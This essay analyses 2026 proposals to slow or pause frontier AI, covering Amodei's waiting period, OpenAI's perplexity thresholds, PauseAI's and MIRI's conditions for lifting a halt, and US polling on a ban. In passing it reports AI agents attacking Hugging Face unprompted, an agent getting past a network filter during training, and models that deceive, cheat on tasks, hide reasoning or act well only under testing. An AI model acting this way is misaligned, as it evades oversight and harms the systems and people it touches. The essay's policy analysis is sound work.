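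One sceptic quoted in Scientific American said that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Others pointed out that Anthropic had made its call days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Musk did join the executives who agreed with Amodei in September, but agreeing did not oblige him to do anything.

Conditional offers can also deadlock. If three companies each promise to stop if the other two do, all three can keep their promises forever without anyone stopping, because each is waiting for the others. Treaties usually avoid this by naming the countries that must ratify and a date when the obligations begin, and companies could do the same in a contract.

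Competition law might be an obstacle, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei thinks some useful forms of cooperation would need government support for this reason. Altman said OpenAI could start without an exemption. Two chief executives of AI companies told the UN Security Council in September that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But the day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation.

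Mowshowitz also repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound everyone who mattered. Amodei argues against a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and thinks people can build it safely. A pause that China also kept would remove only the first of these reasons. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still object, in which case Amodei is offering to slow down with others but not to stop with them.

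### Slowing in place of stopping

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adopted the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the title of a letter published that July, and linked to the letter. Amodei was newly concerned because AI was now speeding up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

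He also explained that he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because that year's models could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and he thinks researchers could learn enough from them in an extra year or two to make disaster much less likely. This is a direct answer to Yudkowsky, who doubts that weak systems can teach researchers what they need to know about strong ones. But his argument supports a halt to new training as much as a slowdown, because researchers could study existing models during either.

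Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, as some banks do with supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, they would continue to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei and Altman both stressed that pacing does not mean stopping.

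Amodei was more specific in his second essay, on 30 November, which sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes each of them. A company would assess a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model, when its staff start using it, and before release. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and resident evaluators would watch the work. The other two principles set limits through a waiting period and safety standards tied to capability. An agency could block the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the matching standard.

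Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape control if it were too far beyond human understanding. They would therefore limit how much smarter than people AI may become and require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

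| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would set the limit | When the limit would rise or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | The speed of frontier development | An international organisation | When safety work had caught up |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Not stated |
| Amodei, November 2026, waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | Law, with an agency able to extend it | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
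| Amodei, November 2026, safety standards | Training and deployment above set levels of capability | An agency, under law | When the model met the standard for its level |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed people, and each step towards that | Standards shared between companies | As safety methods and human abilities improved |

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They did say that before passing it, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing, because stronger models have become harder to monitor. Brockman has explained that models increasingly do their computation without writing out their reasoning, as Business Today's *Sam Altman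 warns of AI takeover* reported.

### Measuring a model by its surprise

OpenAI wants to base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. If the model gives the fragments that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose the model gives the next four fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. It is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

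Pachocki, who put the idea forward a week earlier, has conceded that companies' figures are hard to compare and, more seriously, that perplexity misses the gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one pre-trained model, that model's perplexity would not have revealed the difference between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore leave the same loophole as a cap on pre-training. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one, and the first threshold would not depend on perplexity alone.

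### How much a waiting period would slow

Amodei's waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement. When a company finished training a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve the next generation, which would give people time to study it. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic has begun its own trial with a 14-day period, counted from the end of training. In the meantime, it does security and safety research with models it has judged safe.

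The effect depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the company could keep using. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research, the new one would triple it, and the company finishes a model every 120 days. The table gives the average speed under each waiting period, counting research without AI as 1. The last column gives the number of generations a year that could each help build the next if training took no time.

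| Waiting period | Average speed of research | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | No limit |
| 14 days | 2.9 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2.25 | 4 |

With these figures, which are invented but not far-fetched, research under a 90-day wait would still be more than twice as fast as it would be without AI. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, made much the same complaint to TechCrunch, saying that Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement but that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating".

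Amodei's case looks stronger in the last column. If AI could one day design and train its successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would limit a runaway process to about four generations a year, whereas Anthropic's 14 days would allow about 26. The wait would do little now, but it would matter a great deal in that scenario, which is Amodei's worst fear. However, it covers only models that are much more capable than the last. A company could avoid the wait by training many slightly better models, unless the law compared each one with the last model that had completed the full wait.

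### Critics on both sides

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that scientists do not know how to establish reliably what a model might do in future, so companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the observatory's treaty and every company policy that relies on tests would fail for the same reason. Even so, a test that misses some dangerous models but catches others is better than no test, provided that officials do not treat a pass as proof of safety.

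Mowshowitz worries that companies would satisfy the rules only on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept a different policy for itself. He also reports that companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Amodei's plan depends on those evaluators, since he presents them as the way to check every other commitment.

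Some members of Congress wanted more from the start. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted GPT-6 Astra withdrawn from public use at once if OpenAI could not guarantee its safety and monitor it effectively. Sanders compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. His bill with Casar would freeze the most advanced work immediately.

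Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected from the other side that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's mocking blog post *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei does want clear procedures before an agency can block a model, but they would not help much against an agency that the largest companies had captured.

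### What started and ended the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at release for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Brockman said it also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it held its largest planned run until 28 August.

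OpenAI's September pause of training and evaluation began after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, which left the decision to OpenAI. Altman and Brockman said in November that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and used it to argue that other companies should have to meet the same standards.

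Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training from November to January to better protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than a hundred others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and began requiring the most sensitive models to run only on tightly restricted clusters.

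Anthropic has separately postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, releases will resume when the company is better at detecting misuse. The release pause cannot have begun long before Amodei announced it, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A company that waits alone risks falling behind competitors such as Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed first place for the last of them on an index of coding agents.

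## Lifting a pause when systems are proven safe

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart the training it had paused in August 2026, whereas PauseAI wants a pause that developers cannot end on their own judgement. Its October 2024 proposal would allow the training of general AI systems above a threshold only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Even a safe system would need "strong democratic control", because PauseAI considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country. If the alignment problem is never solved, PauseAI believes such systems should never be trained.

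When PauseAI rewrote the proposal in February 2025, it kept all three conditions but changed much of the text around them. It now called for a "temporary pause" and, instead of comparing models with GPT-4, covered any model expected to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent, so the threshold hardly changed. The new test is easier to check once a model exists, but also easier to evade, since a developer could leave the exam subjects out of the training data and still build a model that programs very well. PauseAI kept its limits on size and training compute, which would cover the largest of these models.

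Calling the pause "temporary" expresses a hope, because under the same proposal it might never end. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI used a more accurate phrase in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), writing that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" it knows how to keep them safe. They also called the pause an instrument and said they would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

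PauseAI has also changed its position on vetoes. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty. In 2025 it wanted a faster process that no single country could block, with the United States and China both involved. By April 2026 it had made the pause harder to lift by adding a veto on deployment. A "sufficiently large coalition" of countries could block a superhuman system that was already safe, for reasons such as disliking its instructions or values.

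### Is safe AI possible, or is this system safe?

PauseAI describes the end of the pause in two ways that would work very differently. Under one, set out in PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, development resumes when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". PauseAI's *FAQ* has nearly the same condition. Both versions depend on what people know how to build, so the pause could end for everyone on the same day once somebody had found a safe method.

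Under the treaty text, the pause instead lifts one system at a time. A developer that can guarantee the safety of its own model may train it, while all others must keep waiting. The pause therefore has no single end date and becomes a licensing system in which nearly every application fails at first.

Critics worry that a pause would let less cautious developers catch up with the leading laboratories, which were founded by people worried about AI risk. PauseAI answers that this is a fair objection to a pause with an end date, but not to one that lasts until developers can prove AI safe. That answer works only if every developer has to prove its own system safe. If one laboratory's discovery ended the pause for all, a careless rival could ignore the safe method and use a cheaper one.

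Under either version, whoever wants to resume bears the burden of proof. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's conditional treaty, work continues unless the testing institutes find a danger. The outcomes differ only when the evidence is unclear, which will be most of the time. The observatory would then let the developer proceed, while PauseAI would make it wait.

In 1938, Congress began requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. PauseAI's proposal is similar, but it would require evidence of safety before an AI system is built.

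### What would count as proof

PauseAI does not define a guarantee. The word "provably" suggests mathematics, and engineers can prove things about software. They write down exactly what a program must never do and what they assume about the machine it runs on, then prove that no input can make the program do it. A simple program checks each step of the proof, so the developer does the hard work and the regulator needn't trust the developer's judgement.

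The regulator does have to trust the list of things the program must never do. Nobody knows how to write "does not harm people" in a form that a proof could use, and a valid proof of the wrong statement would let a dangerous system through. Large AI models are also unusually hard to prove things about because nobody designed their inner workings. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that automatic training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. No one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. A developer might prove something narrower, for example that a model can reach the internet only through one monitored connection. That would be useful, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model was safe.

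A regulator could accept a safety case instead, a written argument of the kind that nuclear operators and now OpenAI prepare. An AI developer might make three claims: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it would not try to, and the safeguards would stop it if it did. Suppose each claim has one chance in twenty of being wrong. A catastrophe requires all three to be wrong, so if the errors are independent, the risk is

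1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/8,000

The errors may well not be independent. A model that was good at deceiving people might have hidden its abilities and its aims, and worked out how to get past the safeguards. Even a one in a hundred chance of such a flaw would make the risk at least eighty times what the safety case claimed.

A regulator would have to look for such common causes, while the developer, who knows the system best, has a strong incentive not to dwell on them. The regulator would also have to choose an acceptable level of risk, because if it took "guaranteed" literally it would never approve anything. Even Tegmark's strict figure for nuclear reactors, less than one meltdown in 10,000 years, allows some risk. MIRI's researchers raise the more basic objection that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including "regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, a regulator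 might still reject a bad safety case, but it could not be sure that a case was good.

Passing evaluations is the easiest standard to apply. Suppose testers give a model n tests and it passes all of them. If it really fails at a rate p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, the testers need

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

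About 30,000 tests without a failure would show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Running that many tests is feasible, but a model that passed them could still fail up to 100,000 times a day if it answered a billion requests daily. Ruling out failures more common than one in a billion would take three billion tests, all without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaved well only when it recognised that it was being tested would pass any number of them. The developer is supposed to show that its model is safe, but once a pass counts as proof, the burden tends to shift to the testers, who have to find something wrong.

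PauseAI agrees that evaluations are not enough, yet it relies on them to show before release that a model has no dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people, planning strategically or writing code. Ordinary chatbots write code, so on a literal reading no modern general system could be released, however well its makers controlled it. PauseAI does say that the test will need agreed standards. Those standards would have to specify how much of each ability is too much.

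The remaining possibility is that "proven" means whatever satisfies an expert body. PauseAI's international agency would approve large training runs and meet regularly to discuss progress in safety research. Its members could weigh a proof, a safety case and test results together, an advantage over any single standard. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) describes an earlier plan that would have kept restrictions in place until "experts and policymakers are confident". This condition is much looser than PauseAI's, because people can be confident without proof.

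PauseAI doesn't say who would sit on the agency, how they would vote or what they would have to publish. Members who had read the same papers might all make the same mistake, and a company could hire them afterwards. Even a careful agency that wrongly approved only one in a hundred unsafe applications would, after considering seventy of them, more likely than not have approved at least one. If superintelligence is as dangerous as PauseAI fears, one wrong approval would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

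### Proving a system safe before anyone has built it

Under PauseAI's rule, a developer needs a guarantee of safety before training a model, but much of the evidence exists only after training. The table shows what evidence a company could offer if it applied to train a model with ten times GPT-4's training compute.

| Standard | Evidence the company could have before training | Evidence it could have only afterwards |
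|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | Proofs about the computers the model will run on and their connections | Proofs about the finished weights |
| Safety case | Security plans, results from smaller models, a forecast | The new model's behaviour under those safeguards |
| Evaluations | Results from smaller models | Results from the new model |
| Expert approval | Anything above that persuades the members | Their view of the finished model |

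In every row, the evidence available beforehand is about either the model's surroundings or a different, weaker model. PauseAI acknowledges this problem on its researchers' page about the risks of a pause, conceding that most people think some safety work has to proceed step by step alongside more capable systems, and that a pause without exceptions might therefore fail.

PauseAI's solution is for the agency to approve certain training runs, so that scientists can learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". This is circular if "assure" means "guarantee", because the developer would need proof of safety before running the experiment meant to provide it. The proposal makes sense if the developer has to assure the safety of only a small step. For example, the agency might let a company train a model with twice the compute of the last, check whether it behaved as predicted, and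 then approve another doubling. Going from GPT-4's compute to ten times as much would take three or four doublings.

A series of small steps works if danger increases gradually. If some ability appears suddenly, the prediction will fail on the step where failure would do the most harm. MIRI's low cap is meant to avoid this risk.

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, puts more weight on studying existing models. She complains that scholars outside the companies cannot keep up, because peer review takes so long that their papers usually describe models at least a year old. Nearly everyone with current knowledge works for the industry or depends on it. In what she calls Pause World, the models would stop changing, and independent investigators could examine both the models and how companies made them. She thinks a legitimate scientific consensus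 could then form.

Scientists might find out in this way why existing models deceive people or cheat on tasks, and whether a proposed remedy lasts. But they would need the models' weights and training records, which companies guard closely. PauseAI's treaty text mentions inspections of developers but gives outside scientists no right of access. Adding one would be a small change compared with the rest of the treaty, and without it a pause could leave the companies' own staff as the only people able to prove that a system is safe.

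Elmore does not assume that the research will succeed. She asks whether alignment is possible at all, or whether AI must stay "below a certain line forever", and what principled reason there would be for putting the line in one place rather than another. Scientists would need to predict which abilities appear at which point, but they could test those predictions only up to the line. Evidence from below the line might show that it was too low, if a model close to it proved harmless, but could hardly show that it was exactly right.

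If none of this is enough, PauseAI would try to use other technologies to make people more intelligent, which Yudkowsky and Soares also favour. MIRI's researchers call it a gamble to have AI do the alignment research. They also considered getting useful work from an untrusted AI by limiting and checking what it did. They doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident in this method, but don't rule it out.

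### How a strict standard can make a pause permanent

A pause that lasts until developers meet the safety standard could still be in force fifty years later, and so amount to a ban that the government never voted for. Because work stays illegal until somebody proves it safe, developers face the same prohibition whether the safety problem has not been solved yet or cannot be solved. PauseAI's rule that nobody should train these systems if alignment proves impossible therefore adds little in practice, and no agency would ever have to certify that alignment was impossible.

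The standard itself might be impossible to meet. Many safety researchers fear an AI that hides its aims even under close examination. Good behaviour would not rule this out, so a developer would need to read the model's aims directly from its weights, which nobody can do yet. If the agency requires the developer to rule out deception completely, the pause will last until somebody can, which could take decades or never happen.

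In another version of its page about the risks of a pause, PauseAI would wait for a "good enough consensus" that people know how to align AI however powerful it becomes. Accepting a "good enough" consensus lowers the standard, but requiring it to cover AI of any power raises the standard much higher. A laboratory that could show beyond doubt that a model ten times GPT-4's size was safe would still have to wait, because its method might fail on a superintelligence. The laboratory could go ahead if the agency judged each system separately.

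Requiring democratic control could also prolong the pause after the safety problem had been solved. PauseAI doesn't say how large a coalition must be to veto a system. If a third of the UN's 193 members were enough, 65 countries could block a safe AI because of its values, and 65 governments could easily object to any particular set of values on religion or free speech. Many of those governments would not be democracies. Elmore expects a body like the UN to give democratic countries oversight while they deal with the others through diplomacy. She thinks even a treaty between the United States and China would represent more people than the present race does. She may be right, but representing more people is a much weaker condition than "strong democratic control".

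PauseAI discusses a related fear of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried early about AI but thinks that people might one day worry too much. AI development as a whole could become taboo or illegal, and humanity would lose its benefits and might face other disasters that AI could have helped it avoid. PauseAI replies that the way to prevent this is to state clearly when development should resume, and that it would ban only the largest general models. The first reply would be stronger if PauseAI had settled on one condition. A supporter who read "guaranteed" and a politician who read "good enough consensus" could both quote PauseAI and still disagree for years about whether the pause should be over.

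### How a loose standard can end it too soon

An agency that accepted test results as proof could end the pause within months. Companies with idle data centres and governments that expected to win the race afterwards would lobby for this. PauseAI expects any real pause to be a political compromise, and warns that a badly enforced one might be worse than no pause.

How suddenly the pause ended would matter as well as when. PauseAI takes up an argument by the AI researcher Nora Belrose about what would happen if chips kept improving during a pause. Their performance for a given price doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, after t years the same money buys

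2^(t/2.5)

times as much computation, which is 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, ten years would bring a further factor of about 59,000, and the two together would multiply what a given budget could train by nearly a million. An agency that lifted the whole pause at once would be relying on evidence from small models to judge enormously more capable ones.

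PauseAI would also restrict improvements in hardware and algorithms, though it admits that algorithms would be harder to police. It stresses that the conditions for lifting the pause would apply to models trained on better chips. That would protect people if the agency had to approve each system. If lifting the pause instead meant ending it for all systems at once, a cautious agency would do better to raise the threshold in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and ask for new evidence at each stage.

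The technical body in MIRI's draft agreement could raise the training thresholds in stages this way, unless the United States or China vetoed the change.

### What MIRI would accept

MIRI's researchers do not ask for proof. Their halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they suggest four conditions for lifting it, while leaving the details open to debate:

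- researchers in alignment have spent years successfully solving problems in their field
- there is an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence
- strong controls prevent the misuse and spread of AI
- a globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution

The record of solved problems avoids some of the difficulty with PauseAI's guarantee, because it tests the researchers instead of a system that nobody has built. They could start building that record with existing models. In the same paper, MIRI's researchers complain that developers still cannot stop people from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from lying and cheating on their tasks. If the field fixed all of these problems and the fixes lasted for several years, outsiders would have some reason to trust its judgement on harder ones.

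A safety record compiled on weaker models would be a limited reason to lift a pause. MIRI's researchers expect much tougher problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, so the record might reveal little about the problems that matter most. This is presumably why they also want a consensus about superintelligence itself. They do not say how strong that consensus must be, and if it never formed, their halt would presumably continue.

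The global project would make the halt end differently from the pause PauseAI proposes. PauseAI does not propose putting AI development into a single organisation, which it considers a single point of failure, though it would let countries discuss a joint project once a pause had ended the race. MIRI's researchers would set up the project before the halt ended, so companies might not be allowed to resume frontier development when it was lifted. This comes close to the monopoly that Dean Ball feared, although several governments would be watching the project.

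The Executive Council would decide whether to lift the halt. It acts only when the United States and China agree, so either country could keep the halt in place even if the other were convinced by the evidence. PauseAI's proposal sets an even higher bar, because a large group of countries could block a safe system that both superpowers wanted. World leaders might also add conditions, such as progress on unemployment and the concentration of power, and each would give someone another reason to refuse.

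MIRI's researchers designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. Leaders who had planned for a long halt could end it early, but if they had planned for a short one, they would have to negotiate an extension while companies were preparing to resume development.

They also concede that leaders might end the halt without meeting any of these conditions, because they feared that a secret project would build superintelligence first. Suppose the leaders put the chance of this happening in the next ten years at c, the chance that it would end in catastrophe at d, and the chance that their own supervised project would end in catastrophe at r. If avoiding catastrophe is all they care about, they should lift the halt when

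c × d > r

Suppose a secret project has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and, if it succeeds, a 90 per cent chance of ending badly. The overall chance of a bad outcome from that project is 27 per cent. They would then go ahead with a project of their own that had a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, because that risk is lower.

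## Lifting a ban on scientific consensus and public support

MIRI's researchers would leave the decision to end a halt to experts and governments. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which Hardin quotes in full, also requires public support. Its prohibition is "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

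The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a government could keep the ban even after scientists and the public had agreed. Scientists must also agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. If they all believed that a careful team could do it but expected the leading company to cut corners, the ban would stay. Such agreement requires predicting how companies and governments will behave, which AI researchers are no better placed to do than anyone else who follows the industry.

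### Whose consensus

The institute did not say whose opinion counts. Surveys are the closest measure of consensus, and PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists several. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers put the chance of "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" at 14 per cent on average, with a median of 5 per cent. In 2023 the average was between 14 and 19.4 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. AI safety researchers who answered a survey on the Alignment Forum, a website for their field, gave higher estimates. Their median was 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe caused by too little technical research, and 30 per cent for one caused by AI systems that did not do what their operators intended. Individual answers ranged from about 1 to about 99 per cent.

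These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. Some individual researchers have given more recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk from present models was low, but he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But researchers who choose to give estimates in public aren't a representative sample, and a company that wanted to show a consensus could find others whose estimates supported its position.

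A government that polled AI researchers in general would start much closer to the consensus needed to lift a ban than one that polled safety researchers. Safety researchers know the problem best, but people who already fear AI are more likely to enter their field. Many AI researchers have never worked on controlling AI. Staff at AI companies know the newest models but often hold shares in their employers.

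Whether the ban lifts also depends on what share of experts counts as "broad" consensus. If a government required nine in ten experts to put the chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, the 2022 survey would not meet the test, because its median of 5 per cent means that at least half the respondents put the chance at 5 per cent or more. If the government required only a median of 5 per cent or less, the same survey would pass. Yet 82 per cent of the researchers surveyed called the problem of controlling AI important, and it would be wrong to describe them as agreeing that superintelligence would be safe. An average or a median can hide a large minority who expect disaster, so a test of consensus has to measure how many experts dissent.

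Scientists more often establish a consensus by writing an assessment together. For AI, the closest equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts write with the backing of some thirty governments. They summarise the evidence and describe where experts disagree, but don't recommend policies or take a vote. If governments asked, these experts could probably judge whether the evidence for a method of control was strong. But Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and signed the statement, so a company that disliked the verdict would accuse him of making up his mind beforehand.

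The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a more developed method. The panel attaches a stated level of confidence or likelihood to its main findings ("very likely" means at least 90 per cent), and governments approve the summary line by line. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Those 26 years of work concerned a change that was already happening and could be measured, whereas a panel on superintelligence would be judging a system that nobody had built. If governments had to approve its summary, any of them could hold up the finding that would end the ban.

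### The institute's own poll

The institute released a poll alongside its statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description, included in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that defined superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. It added that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

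Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. These two groups make up the institute's 64 per cent. Bryson Gillette called the 16 per cent who wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible "bought in", and another 16 per cent "ambiguous".

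The 5 per cent figure is less reliable. It is the share of respondents in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) who chose "as quickly as possible", and the institute treats them as the only supporters of the status quo. But about 11 per cent chose normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies were developing AI at the time. Max Tegmark went further in the press release, saying that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which counts everyone whose answer was ambiguous or unsure as an opponent.

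### How the question changes the answer

Several other polls have asked Americans whether AI should slow down or stop. The table includes results from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the AP-NORC poll. The percentages for Quinnipiac University's poll come from El Balad's Arabic report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and its dates and sample come from the Korean journalist 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

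| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
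| AI Policy Institute | As above | A ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Just Capital | 18 August 2026, 1,000 adults | "Pausing or slowing" development to allow more careful evaluation of each release | 72% for |
| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
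| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | The pace at which companies should develop powerful AI | 30% pause to assess safety, 47% slow down to assess it, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC | October 2026, adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban among the same voters was 63 per cent or 21 per cent, depending on the alternative they were offered. Asked simply to agree or disagree, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That is close to the Future of Life Institute's demand, but the question offered no rival policy. Quoting any one of these three figures as "support for a ban" therefore means assuming which alternatives, if any, the public has.

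Just Capital describes its 72 per cent as support for a pause, although its question combined pausing with slowing. Quinnipiac offered the two as separate options, and fewer than two in five of the people who wanted either chose the pause. Support for a complete stop is lower still. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether, largely because most thought the United States had to compete. However, CBS asked about AI in general, and people can want better chatbots while opposing superintelligence.

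Data for Progress asked about the two main parts of the Sanders and Casar bill in one question, so a voter who liked the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. Verasight began its question with "Some experts have proposed", which may have nudged people towards agreeing. Such wording seems to add several points to support. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent in favour of a pause, while YouGov's polls found 58 to 61 per cent, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference.

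The polls that PauseAI cites follow a similar pattern. In an AI Policy Institute poll, Americans supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities by 70 per cent to 14, but supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI by only 49 to 20. In Britain, YouGov found that 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 per cent supported outlawing smarter-than-human models. The Sentience Institute found that 69.1 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 62.9 per cent supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. PauseAI gives no dates or samples for these polls, so it is hard to say how much of each gap is due to wording.

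Public support for a ban has probably grown as well. In January 2025, 48 per cent of respondents chose a ban when the AI Policy Institute asked them to choose between that and no regulation, according to Transformer's *Exclusive: Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. The June 2026 figure was 15 points higher, though differences between the samples may account for some of the rise.

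### Support for a ban and consent to end it

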